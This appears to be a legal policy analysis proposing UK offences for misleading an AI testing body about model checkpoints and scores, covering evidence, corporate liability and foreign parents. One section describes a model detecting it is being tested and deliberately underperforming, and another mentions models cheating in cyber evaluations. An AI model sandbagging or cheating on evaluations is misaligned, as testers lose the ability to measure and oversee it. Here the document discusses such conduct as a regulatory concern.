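The draft below combines the most useful parts of the existing offences and fills the gaps in the example. It assumes that another part of the Act lets the testing body issue notices requiring access, information, tests and the preservation of records.

1. A person who gives the testing body access to a checkpoint in response to a notice must also give it a written statement. The statement must identify the checkpoint, give the highest score that any checkpoint held by that person has recorded on each test named in the notice, and identify the checkpoint that achieved it.
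2. A person who supplies a checkpoint in response to a notice represents in writing that it is the one the notice requires, unless they tell the testing body otherwise in writing.
3. A person commits an offence if they give the testing body written information about a model or test that is false or misleading in a material particular, and they know that it is or are reckless as to whether it is.
4. A person commits an offence if they give such information in speech, knowing that it is false or misleading in a material particular.
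5. A person commits an offence if they give such information to someone else, knowing that it is false or misleading in a material particular and that the other person will use it to inform the testing body.
6. A person who learns that written information they gave the testing body is false or misleading in a material particular, or has become so, must correct it within seven days. Knowingly failing to do so is an offence.
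7. A person commits an offence if, intending to mislead the testing body or keep relevant information from it, they:
   - alter a checkpoint or the conditions of a test;
   - destroy, alter or hide a checkpoint or record that they know or suspect the testing body has required or is likely to require;
   - interrupt a test; or
   - threaten, punish or pay another person to prevent them from answering the testing body's questions.
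8. A person who breaches a notice, or a duty in subsection 1 or 6, without reasonable excuse is liable to a civil penalty.
9. The maximum sentence for an offence under this section is two years in prison, a fine or both.

The executive in the example would commit an offence under subsection 3 with or without the letter, because subsection 2 treats supplying the checkpoint as a written statement. A manager who made an honest mistake would not commit an offence, though the company could face a civil penalty. Subsection 5 would cover an engineer who passed a false score to the testing body through the company's lawyers.

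Subsection 6 would apply if the developer truthfully gave 48% as its highest score and the 71% result arrived two days later. It also covers the kind of failure prosecutors alleged against Forkner at Boeing. Seven days may be too long if a release is imminent, so a notice could set an earlier deadline, with a civil penalty for missing it.

Some testers may think subsection 4 too lenient because it lets people give careless spoken answers without committing a crime. Others may think that any liability for spoken answers will make engineers cautious. The compromise seems reasonable because testers can ask for an important answer in writing, where recklessness is enough for an offence. Developers may object that subsection 2 attributes to them a statement they did not make. They can avoid this by writing one sentence saying that the checkpoint is not the one the notice requires.

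The clause would not cover a developer that avoided finding out how strong its newest checkpoint was. If nobody had run the named test on that checkpoint, the developer could truthfully report 48% as its highest recorded score. To prevent this, the testing body would have to require the developer to run the test, with a civil penalty for refusing.

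## What would a prosecutor have to prove, and what defences would remain?

Under subsection 3 of the model clause, to convict the executive who sent the 48% checkpoint, a prosecutor would have to prove that he gave the testing body false or misleading written information, that the error was material, and that he knew of it or was reckless. How hard this is depends largely on what the information was about. A false statement about a score in the developer's files is fairly easy to expose because the files show the actual score, but a false statement about what a model can do is much harder to expose because two honest teams can test the same model and get very different results.

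### Intention, knowledge and recklessness

Intention matters most for the tampering and deletion offences in subsection 7. A person intends a result if they act in order to bring it about. A jury may also infer intention if the result was virtually certain and the person knew it. An engineer who wipes test logs to free disk space, knowing that the testers will lose them for good, is therefore at some risk of conviction.

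Suspicion alone is not knowledge, but English courts generally treat a person who deliberately avoids finding out as if they knew. An executive who suspects that a stronger checkpoint exists and tells staff not to send him the score table could not safely rely on the defence that he never saw it.

Under the modern test, set by the House of Lords in *R v G* (2003), a person is reckless only if they are aware of a risk and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances they know of, to take it. In that case, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers under a wheelie bin and left, assuming the fire would burn out, according to E-law Resources' *R v G & R*. It spread to a shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. The Lords quashed the boys' convictions. The reason, according to the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, is that conviction of a serious crime should depend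 on a culpable state of mind as well as a harmful result.

An executive who never wondered whether the letter was true is therefore not reckless, however careless he was. Many people would find that too lenient on a well-paid manager, but the company can still face a civil penalty.

A financial services case shows how a court might treat a manager who did see the risk. Markos Markou ran a mortgage broker whose professional insurance lapsed in May 2017, so it could not lawfully carry on regulated business. He told an adviser once, orally, to take on no new business, and did not check that she obeyed. The firm processed at least ten new applications. In December 2024 the Court of Appeal found that he had known there was no insurance and had unreasonably run an obvious risk. Markou then sought to appeal to the Supreme Court, partly over the recklessness test.

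By the same reasoning, an executive could well be reckless if he says "send them the best one" and signs the letter without checking, knowing that the checkpoint register is a mess. But *Markou* was a civil case, and a criminal court would have to be sure of what the executive knew.

### How far an honest score can move

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI, 2026) measured the effect of test conditions. The main experiment covered six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks, ten times per task. They could use far more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than most published tests allow. They could also submit more than one answer, and in half the runs they were told whether each answer was right.

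| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Raised limit | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

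The two large gains varied a great deal between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 tasks. Repeated submissions also raised average scores, by 6.4 to 17.3 points depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 when it was not. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods, so a determined developer could probably get better performance from the same models.

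The effect on hacking tests can be larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. For the most capable models, this length rose from roughly two hours to 14 when the token limit rose from 2.5 million to 50 million. A developer using a different limit from AISI's could therefore honestly report 14 hours for a model that AISI had put at two, or the reverse.

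AISI acknowledges that its 2.5-million limit and simple tools understate what models can do, but it keeps the limit partly to compare models. A prosecutor could hardly accuse a developer of lying if it used the same limit and said so. But if the developer reported "two hours" as the most the model could do and didn't mention the limit, the figure would be accurate but misleading.

The jury would also have to decide whether that omission was material. The three older Acts do not define "material", but a court would probably ask whether the missing fact could have affected what the testers did or concluded. By that standard, leaving out the token limit could matter a great deal for a FrontierMath score and hardly at all for a HealthBench score. The jury would need expert evidence about the particular test, and the experts might disagree.

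On some tests, differences in set-up could explain the whole gap between the 48% and 71% checkpoints. That would help the executive if he were charged with misstating which model was "most capable". If the notice had instead asked for the highest recorded score, the prosecution would need to prove only that the 71% result was in the records and that he knew it was there, or knew it might be and took that risk without good reason.

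### What the records could prove

The evidence would come mainly from the developer's own systems.

| Record | What it could prove | Explanation the prosecution would have to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint register and file fingerprints (hashes) | Which file the testers used, and that the stronger one already existed | An engineer loaded the wrong file |
| Internal test logs | That the 71% score came before the letter, and under what settings | The result came from a software fault, or from the model cheating |
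| Messages | That the executive had seen the score | He received the message but never read it |
| Release approval | That he had chosen the stronger checkpoint for customers | He signed papers that a colleague had summarised for him |
| Staff testimony | What he said when he chose the weaker one | The witness is protecting themselves or settling a grudge |

The first two kinds of record show that the letter was false, but not the executive's state of mind. Messages and approvals are more useful for that. Barclays told the FCA in a 2019 letter that its chief executive, Jes Staley, did not have a close relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, according to the Upper Tribunal's *Staley v FCA* (2025). The FCA relied on Staley's own emails to show that he had recklessly approved a misleading letter. In them he had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, as the FCA's *Upper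 Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025) notes. Staley denied that the letter was misleading, but the tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles in finance.

Some documents carry more weight as evidence than others. In the Upper Tribunal's *Saranac Partners Limited v The Financial Conduct Authority*, the FCA accused an executive of lying in an interview about when he had first learned of a report. The tribunal declined to rely on a note of a meeting, but found from undisputed documents and his own testimony that he had knowingly given false evidence. Automatic logs with reliable timestamps would be harder to challenge than the minutes of a meeting. Both cases were civil, so neither shows that the same documents would have satisfied a jury.

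The most believable defence could be that the developer only had a better checkpoint after it supplied the one AISI tested. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of its Mythos Preview model. AISI's initial evaluation used the older one, and the newer one became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. A developer can therefore supply its best checkpoint in good faith and have a better one soon afterwards. The prosecution would need the dates of the better checkpoint's file, its score and the letter, which might be only hours apart in a fast-moving training run.

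The executive might also say that he thought the 71% result was not genuine. This could be plausible, because every model in AISI's analysis of conduct in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat some of the time. A jury might accept that he believed 48% was the real maximum if an engineer had warned him that the stronger checkpoint had found the answers online, but probably not if engineers had checked the runs and told him they were sound. A notice can avoid this problem by requiring disputed scores too, and the developer can still explain why it distrusts them.

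### When the model behaves differently under test

A model might detect that it is being tested and perform worse without any employee knowing. The developer's letter could then be wrong about the model's abilities, but nobody would have the mental element of an offence. A statement that 48% was the highest recorded score would still be true.

The position changes if somebody noticed. Say a researcher reads the model's written reasoning, sees several remarks about being in a test, and warns a manager that the score may be too low. If the manager then signs an unqualified statement that the model cannot carry out a serious attack, the manager is probably reckless. Whether the researcher's knowledge also counts as the company's is a separate question.

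General awareness that models can behave oddly should not be enough for a conviction. Every developer now has that awareness, so almost any statement about a model would become risky to sign. A developer can reasonably take the risk that its statement is wrong if it describes what it tested and says what it does not know.

Errors discovered later are more awkward, because the seven days that subsection 6 allows for a correction start only when the developer learns of the error. Researchers may suspect for weeks that a model is underperforming before they can show it, and a defence lawyer would argue that the company had "learned" nothing until the final experiment. The testing body could deal with this by requiring developers to report credible internal evidence of underperformance, with a civil penalty for failing to do so. That would produce some false alarms, but this seems better than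 arguing in court about when a suspicion became knowledge.

### A duty to keep records, or proof of dishonesty

Parliament could require prosecutors to prove dishonesty instead of knowledge or recklessness. The test for dishonesty would be the one used in fraud cases, which Corporate Compliance Insights traces to the Supreme Court's decision in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). Requiring dishonesty would protect anyone whose conduct was technically wrong but morally excusable.

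It would also turn many trials into arguments about motive. An executive might admit hiding the 71% checkpoint but say that he feared thieves would steal it during the test, or that American officials had asked him to keep it secret, and some jurors would sympathise. An offence based on knowledge is better for testers, who rely on true answers. The executive's reasons would affect his sentence but would not make the false statement lawful, and he could have refused openly instead.

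A strict duty to keep and disclose specified records is at the other extreme. The testing body would have to show only that it had served a valid notice and that the developer had failed to produce, say, the March entries in its checkpoint register. It would not have to prove anyone's state of mind, and experts would not have to argue about the model's true abilities.

A duty to keep records matters because the other offences depend heavily on documents. Without it, the developer with the worst records would be the safest from prosecution. But the duty would penalise disorder as well as deceit, and a small company can lose a disk, so it should fall on the company, carry a civil penalty and allow a defence of reasonable excuse. It cannot replace the criminal offence, because a fine for a missing register does not distinguish lying from poor administration.

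A hardware failure despite proper backups would probably be a reasonable excuse, but forgetting or finding the search expensive probably would not. It is much less certain whether a request from a foreign government would count. The withholding of models from AISI in September 2026 showed that such requests can happen. The Act should say whether they excuse non-compliance or only reduce the penalty, because leaving this to the first court case would be unfair to staff caught between two governments.

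### Who has to prove the excuse

What a prosecutor must prove depends on the statute's wording, and one section in Part XI of the financial services Act uses two versions. A court can punish someone for ignoring a demand only if it is satisfied that they did so "without reasonable excuse". Someone who destroys documents is guilty "unless he shows" that he did not intend to conceal the facts.

The second version appears to put the burden on the defendant. This may mean that the defendant must persuade the court that the excuse is more likely than not to be true. Or it may mean that they only have to produce enough evidence to raise the excuse, after which the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords held that a defendant had to prove a defence in a drink-driving case but, because of the presumption of innocence, only had to produce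 enough evidence to raise one in a terrorism case.

The phrase "without reasonable excuse" can also leave it unclear who must prove the excuse. In *R v Charles* (2009), the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution had to disprove a reasonable excuse for breaching an anti-social behaviour order. But under section 101 of the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980, a defendant who relies on an "excuse" must prove it. A new Act should therefore state expressly who bears the burden of proof.

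Suppose a developer says that a cooling failure destroyed three days of logs. If this is a defence to a crime, the developer should only have to produce supporting evidence, such as the maintenance report, and the prosecution should then have to prove that the explanation is false, as under the Online Safety Act. For a civil penalty, the developer should have to prove the explanation, because only the developer knows what happened in its data centre and nobody's liberty is at stake.

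### Answers given under compulsion

A duty to answer questions conflicts with the privilege against self-incrimination, the right not to help the prosecution convict you. The leading case concerns Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of Guinness. Government inspectors investigating a takeover interviewed him nine times, and he could have been jailed for up to two years if he had refused to answer. At his trial for offences connected with the takeover, the prosecution spent three days reading extracts from the interviews to the jury.

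In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the prosecution's use of answers Saunders gave in compulsory interviews had made his trial unfair. Some of the answers were denials or neutral facts, but that did not matter because the prosecution had used them to attack his honesty. The court also held that the complexity of corporate fraud could not justify using the answers. But it did not condemn the compulsory interviews themselves, and it said that the right against self-incrimination does not generally cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant or breath samples.

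That distinction is helpful for a model test. Score tables, messages and the checkpoint register usually exist before anyone demands them. A score from a test that the testing body orders the developer to run looks more like a breath sample than a confession, though a defendant could dispute that. An engineer's compelled account of why the company chose the weaker checkpoint is plainly protected in the engineer's own trial.

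British Acts protect the right in different ways. Section 174 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 resembles the Online Safety Act's rule. Prosecutors can use a compelled statement against the person who made it if the charge is giving false information, but on other charges they can use it only if that person raises it first. Section 174 covers only statements to appointed investigators, so a testing law based on it would have to extend the rule to statements made during routine tests.

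Section 20(7) of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is simpler but worse for this purpose. It makes an answer compelled by an inspector inadmissible against the person who gave it, or their spouse or civil partner, "in any proceedings", with no exception for lies. Someone accused of lying in a compelled interview could therefore argue that the prosecution may not tell the court what they said. A judge might well avoid that odd result, but there is no reason to copy the wording.

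Neither section stops the prosecution from using one person's answers against another. The engineer's account could help convict the executive, although the engineer would normally have to repeat it in court.

### *United States v Allen*

American law goes further, as British investigators learned from a case about manipulation of Libor, a benchmark interest rate. Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti were London-based bankers at Rabobank. According to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Second Circuit Overturns Convictions of Two Former Rabobank Employees*, the FCA compelled them to answer questions, then showed their answers to Paul Robson, another suspect, who later testified against them in New York. A jury convicted both men of fraud in November 2015.

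In July 2017 a federal appeals court overturned the convictions. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the use of compelled testimony in an American criminal trial, and the court held that this applies even when a foreign government compelled it. The jury never saw the transcripts, but Robson had read them and then changed his story, so the prosecution had to prove that they had not shaped, altered or affected his evidence. His general denial was not enough to prove this, as Justia's *United States v. Allen* (2017) explains. Cleary Gottlieb (2017) calls this a key challenge for cross-border prosecutions.

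Compulsory questioning could therefore hinder a US prosecution, a risk that UK policymakers could easily overlook. If the testing body made an American engineer explain how the company had chosen a checkpoint, and other witnesses learned of the explanation, US prosecutors might be unable to use those witnesses against the engineer. The ruling does not bind federal courts in California, where several leading developers are based, but a careful prosecutor there would not want to risk a court following it.

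The British side can limit the damage by collecting documents first, recording who reads each compelled answer and keeping those answers away from other witnesses. Where an American prosecution looks likely, British investigators could ask for a voluntary interview, since the decision in *Allen* depended on the testimony being compelled. This weakens the earlier argument for compelling engineers to answer, at least once somebody suspects a crime. In an ordinary test, getting a prompt answer will usually matter more than protecting a possible American prosecution.

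### Lawyers, trade secrets and dangerous tests

Legal professional privilege protects confidential communications with lawyers made to get or give legal advice, and certain documents prepared mainly for litigation. Section 20(8) of the 1974 Act lets people withhold privileged documents from inspectors, and a testing law should do the same. A developer cannot make ordinary test scores privileged by copying them to its legal department. Privilege also does not protect messages in which a client uses a lawyer to further a crime, such as a request for help wording the false letter.

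Privilege could still keep important evidence from prosecutors. In *SFO v ENRC* (2018), which arose from the same investigation as Anna Machkevitch's case, the Court of Appeal held that privilege covered lawyers' notes of interviews with the company's staff, because the company reasonably expected a prosecution. A developer that investigated its own false letter might likewise be able to withhold the most candid accounts. Privilege can also disadvantage an individual defendant. An executive who says that lawyers approved the letter may need their advice to prove it, but the privilege normally belongs to the company, which may want to keep the advice secret.

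Trade secrecy should not excuse a refusal, because a developer could then withhold nearly everything the testers need. Health and safety law lets inspectors obtain such information, but section 28 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 restricts what they may do with it. Similar restrictions on frontier AI testers would have to cover staff who later join a rival developer.

The testing body also needs to keep some of its tests secret, because a set of hacking or biological tasks loses much of its value once developers can train on it, and some of the tasks would be dangerous to publish. Section 20 of the 1974 Act offers a small precedent. A person responsible for the premises can normally insist on being present when an inspector tests a suspect article, unless the inspector thinks that would endanger "the safety of the State".

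A criminal trial makes these secrets harder to protect. The prosecution must disclose material that might reasonably help the defence, and a defendant who disputes a score will ask for the tasks used to produce it. Judges can hear sensitive evidence in private and allow the prosecution to withhold some material. But the House of Lords said in *R v H* (2004) that if a trial cannot be fair without disclosure, the prosecution must disclose the material or drop the case.

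The choice of charge can reduce that risk. If the prosecution had to prove that a model was capable of a serious cyberattack, it might have to reveal how the testers measured that capability. A charge that the executive hid a recorded score of 71% would mainly require the score table, the letter, his messages and the digital fingerprints of two files, so the court would have little reason to examine the model or the tasks.

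## Who would be charged: the company, its directors or a named manager?

A prosecutor could charge whoever knowingly or recklessly gave a false answer, and the company too if that person was senior enough. Convicting a large company has been much easier since June 2026, when a new Act made companies guilty of any crime that a senior manager commits in the course of their job. Directors who neither wrote nor signed the answer are harder to charge. Some existing Acts make them liable if they consented to the company's offence or neglected to prevent it. Others make them liable if the company named them to the regulator as responsible. A testing law should do both, but keep prison for people who knew an answer was false or ignored signs that it might be.

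### How a company can have a guilty mind

A company has no mind of its own, so the law has to treat some person's knowledge or intention as the company's. For decades English courts counted only people who were the company's "directing mind and will". In the leading case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a shop had advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price because its manager had not checked the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and "another person" was at fault. The House of Lords accepted that the shop's manager was another person, not Tesco itself.

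The rule protected large companies even when the accused were top executives. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) alleged that two of Barclays' most senior executives had taken part in a fraud when the bank raised money from Qatar in 2008. In 2018 the High Court refused to let the SFO prosecute the bank. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* explains that, for the bank to be liable, the executives needed full discretion to act independently of the board on the matter. The Barclays board had kept the final say. An AI developer's safety executive would seldom have had that much freedom.

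Parliament first relaxed the rule for economic crimes. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company was guilty if a senior manager committed a listed offence, such as bribery or false accounting, on or after 26 December 2023. Lying to Ofcom was not on the list. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced section 196 on 29 June 2026 and covers every offence. Dechert's *The UK Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) mentions health and safety and competition law among the areas affected. The old rule still applies as an alternative, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

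A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. The manager must commit the offence while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The law firm Travers Smith notes that the act only has to be of a type the manager could normally perform, so the company need not have authorised the crime itself. An executive whose job includes writing to AISI could therefore make the company guilty by lying in a letter.

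The phrase "substantial part" could cause more trouble. A safety team of 60 may be a tiny part of a developer with thousands of staff, even though its decisions affect every release. No court has settled the point. Prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026). A testing law could avoid the argument by requiring a senior manager to sign each answer and treating whoever signs as a senior manager under section 250.

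### Conduct abroad, and companies with good procedures

Section 250 applies to companies incorporated outside the UK. It exempts a company only if all the conduct making up the offence took place abroad and the company would not have been guilty had it done those things itself. A false letter that an American executive delivers to testers in London would probably fall outside the exception, because part of the conduct happened in the UK. If all the conduct happened in California, liability would depend on whether Parliament had made the underlying offence apply overseas.

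Hargreaves (2026) points out in *Section 250* that a company cannot defend itself by showing that it took reasonable precautions. It can be guilty even if the manager was acting against its interests. This could discourage a developer from reporting its own executive's lie, since the report would be evidence against the company. For many economic crimes, prosecutors can offer a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid conviction by paying a penalty and meeting other conditions. According to Osborne Clarke, Parliament did not extend these agreements to all the offences section 250 now covers. Parliament should make them available for misleading the testing body.

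Section 250 also does not cover lies by staff below senior management. The researcher in the earlier example, who saw signs that a model had detected it was in a test, is probably not a senior manager, so the researcher's knowledge would not make the company guilty. English courts have generally refused to add together what several employees separately knew. But if the researcher warned a senior manager who still signed an unqualified statement, that manager's recklessness would be enough to make the company guilty.

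Parliament could close this gap with an offence of failing to prevent staff from misleading the testing body. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been guilty of an offence if an employee or agent commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The prosecution does not have to show that anyone senior knew. A similar offence for model testing would cover a developer whose engineers falsified scores while managers paid no attention, and would give a defence to one that checked its answers properly. But with so few frontier developers, a civil penalty for inaccurate answers might achieve much the same with less effort.

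### Consent, connivance or neglect

Section 37 of the Health and Safety at Work Act makes an officer guilty of the company's offence if the officer consented to or connived at it, or if it was attributable to the officer's neglect. Section 72 of the Competition Act and section 400 of the Financial Services and Markets Act do the same for the offences described earlier. The prosecution must prove that the company committed the offence, but the company need not have been convicted and may no longer exist.

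Consent means knowing the important facts and agreeing to what the company did. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a case about a worker killed while driving a dumper truck, the House of Lords said a jury could infer consent without proof of an express agreement. Connivance is closer to knowing about an offence and letting it happen. Neglect requires less, and in *R v P* (2007) the Court of Appeal held that an officer could be guilty of it without knowing the facts, if the circumstances should have prompted them to ask.

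These provisions do not cover everyone with "manager" in their job title. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal quashed the fire safety convictions of an assistant general manager who had been running a London bookshop while his boss was on holiday. The court said Parliament had meant people with real power to decide company policy. An evaluation lead who runs tests but does not decide what the company tells the government would probably not be covered.

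Section 250 extends the reach of these provisions. Until 2026 a large company was seldom guilty of an offence that required a particular state of mind, so its directors could seldom be liable for consenting to one or allowing it through neglect. Now a safety executive's lie makes the company guilty, and a director who failed to supervise the executive could then be guilty too and face up to two years in prison, even without knowing about the lie.

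A testing law should make senior officers criminally liable for the company's deception only if they consented to it or connived in it, as section 14 of the Bribery Act 2010 does for bribery. Criminal liability for neglect goes too far for an offence of deception, so the law should leave neglect to civil penalties.

### The named senior manager

Under the Online Safety Act, a company's named senior manager must take all reasonable steps to prevent the company's information offences, so they can't easily say that somebody else was responsible. They have a defence if they held the job too briefly to do anything, or did not know that the company had named them.

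The idea came partly from child safety campaigners. In *Making the paper tiger roar?*, Burrows recalls being unsure at first whether criminal sanctions were wise, then concluding from other regulated industries that nothing else would focus executives' minds. This is a campaigner's judgement rather than a measured effect, and nobody appears to have prosecuted a named manager yet.

The named manager's liability also depends on the company's. If a junior employee deceived everybody, the company would not have knowingly given a false answer, so the manager could not be convicted of that offence, however poor the checks were. A civil penalty for failing to take reasonable steps would cover this case if it did not depend on the company's guilt. The Act should also stop the company from paying the manager's penalty, as the FCA's rules do in finance.

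Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* already lets ministers apply Ofcom's information powers to AI services by regulation. Those powers are in a chapter of the Online Safety Act that also contains the named manager's offence. Ministers must report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have already produced draft regulations. But the power concerns illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services to commit certain serious crimes. It covers internet services, so it would not apply to a checkpoint that a developer kept to itself.

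### What peers proposed in 2026

Parliament has debated executives' liability twice during the passage of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In February the MP David Chadwick proposed making boards accountable for cyber-resilience (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). MPs voted against the proposal, according to the title of Hinks's *MPs vote against boardroom cybersecurity legislation* (2026).

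Baroness Morgan of Cotes's Lords amendment, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would have let regulators fine senior executives personally if a company's breach involved their consent, connivance or neglect. It covered chief executives, directors and people in similar roles. The penalties were civil, so nobody could have gone to prison, and there was no separate maximum for individuals.

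In September, peers debated whether executives should be personally liable under the cybersecurity Bill. Baronesses Kidron and Ludford argued that a change of culture had to start at the top, according to SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that the Bill's fines for companies were already substantial and that later regulations would require boards to oversee security.

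Bassill, who has run security for large companies, thinks the minister was wrong. In his experience, the executives responsible have often left with their bonuses by the time the company is fined. He adds that banks still manage to recruit chief executives despite rules that hold them personally accountable. His evidence is mostly anecdotal. The minister's promised duty on boards would help with poor supervision but do little about an executive who had decided to mislead.

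Another amendment on the same list shows why a new offence needs a provision on officers. Lord Clement-Jones proposed up to two years in prison for AI providers that broke rules on emergency shutdowns. The provider would normally be a company, which cannot go to prison, and the amendment did not mention its officers. To charge them, prosecutors would have had to rely on the general law about helping or encouraging a crime.

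The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the Bill on 24 November, and it was due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### Clause 22 of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

ControlAI's draft goes much further than the peers did. Under clause 22, anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence is guilty of it too, and so is anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to it. The clause is not limited to officers or managers.

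An accused individual has a defence only if they show three things: that they did not intend to take part in activities that might amount to an offence, that they could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and that they took all reasonable steps to avoid it. An engineer who innocently loaded the wrong checkpoint without asking to see the notice would meet the first condition but could still fail the third. The draft does not specify whether she would have to prove the defence or only raise it.

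Under the draft, seniority matters only at sentencing, and only for the main offences of building or running a superintelligent system. Clause 24 would make the draft somewhat less harsh by giving immunity to whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. Even so, an engineer reading clause 22 might reasonably decide that it was safest to avoid the testers altogether.

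### A London subsidiary and its American parent

Suppose a London company with an American parent receives the notice asking for the most capable checkpoint. The parent's head of research, who knows both scores, tells the London office to send the checkpoint that scored 48% and call it the strongest. The London evaluation lead has also seen the 71% score and warns the safety executive that the letter would be false, but drafts it when he insists. The executive signs it without checking.

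The table assumes that the model clause is in force and that Parliament has added each of the other routes to it.

| Route | Evaluation lead | Safety executive | Parent's head of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing the offence, or helping or ordering someone to | Exposed | Exposed, as at least reckless | Exposed |
| Making their company guilty (section 250) | Too junior | London company, if he is a senior manager | Parent, if she is a senior manager |
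| Consent, connivance or neglect | Not an officer | Exposed, if an officer | Only for an offence by the parent |
| Named senior manager | Too junior to name | Exposed, if named | Exposed, if named |
| Baroness Morgan's civil penalty | Not covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
| Clause 22 | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The London company might name the safety executive as its responsible manager, but he cannot ensure a truthful answer if someone in California chooses the checkpoint. The Act should therefore require the group to name the person who controls that choice, wherever they work, as well as someone in Britain who can answer the testers' questions.

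If the head of research instead tells the London company that no stronger checkpoint exists, the lead and the executive believe the letter is true. Neither they nor the London company then commits an offence, although the company could face a civil penalty if it had no reasonable excuse. Subsection 5 of the model clause would still cover the head of research, because she gave the London company false information knowing that it would reach the testers, so everyone guilty would be in America.

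She might avoid even that by sending the 48% checkpoint without comment and letting staff in London assume it was the strongest. To prevent this, the Act could require the London company to attach a signed statement from whoever chose the checkpoint.

### Junior staff who object

The top row of the table shows a fault in the model clause. The evaluation lead did what the testers would want by warning her boss, yet subsection 5 would make her guilty of an offence for giving him the draft. Her warning would also help to prove that she knew the draft was false. A colleague who saw that happen might decide never to put doubts in writing.

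Parliament could add a defence for employees who had no authority to decide what the company sent. It would apply if they told the named manager in writing that an answer was false before it was sent, or told the testing body promptly afterwards. Some prosecutors would object that an employee could write one careful email and then help with the lie. That is a real risk, but the email would also be some of the best evidence against the executive who ignored it.

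The defence would not help an engineer who invented a score on her own initiative, nor should it. For less clear cases, the Act could require the Director of Public Prosecutions to approve every charge, as the law already does for a company's failure to prevent bribery. That would make it harder for an embarrassed testing body to pursue the most junior person named in the file.

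## Could executives based abroad be prosecuted?

Parliament can extend an offence to conduct abroad with a few lines of drafting, but bringing the defendant to court is much harder because it usually takes a foreign government's help. The US government has been openly hostile to foreign regulation of American technology companies. An American executive who lied to the testing body from California would probably never stand trial in Britain unless she travelled, and an executive in China almost certainly wouldn't.

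### Notices to foreign companies

A developer abroad can be guilty of breaching a British information notice only if the notice binds it. The leading case is the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of KBR, Inc)* (2021). The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American company, and wanted documents that the parent held in the United States. When officers of the parent came to London for a meeting in July 2017, the SFO handed one of them a notice demanding the documents, and ignoring such a notice is a crime.

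The court unanimously held that the SFO had no power to do this. Courts presume that an Act does not apply abroad unless Parliament shows that it should, and the Criminal Justice Act 1987 had no wording to that effect. Parliament had also built a separate system for requesting evidence through foreign governments, with safeguards that the SFO's notice would have bypassed. The High Court had allowed notices to foreign companies with a "sufficient connection" to the UK, but the Supreme Court said this amounted to rewriting the statute.

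A testing law that simply let officials demand a checkpoint from "any person" could fail in the same way. The testing body could still make a London subsidiary hand over its own files, including those kept overseas, but the parent company usually controls the checkpoints.

The courts reached the opposite result in competition law. In 2022 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) demanded documents about a suspected cartel from BMW and Volkswagen, including their German parent companies. BMW's parent refused, partly because it feared breaching German and EU data protection law, and the CMA fined it £30,000 plus £15,000 a day. In *Competition and Markets Authority v Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft* (2024), the Court of Appeal upheld the CMA's power to make these demands. The Competition Act bans cartels that foreign companies agree abroad and carry out in Britain. The judges thought the power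 to investigate should reach equally far, because conspirators could otherwise escape by moving offshore.

The judges in the car makers' case distinguished *KBR* for two reasons that may not help a testing body. Ignoring a CMA notice led only to a civil penalty, and Parliament had created no separate system for requesting competition evidence from abroad. If Parliament made it a crime to ignore the testing body, a foreign developer could argue that its case was closer to KBR's.

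The CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling* reports that both car makers withdrew their Supreme Court appeals in June 2025, and that BMW's penalty fell to zero as part of its settlement. The Supreme Court therefore never decided the point, and the Court of Appeal's ruling stands.

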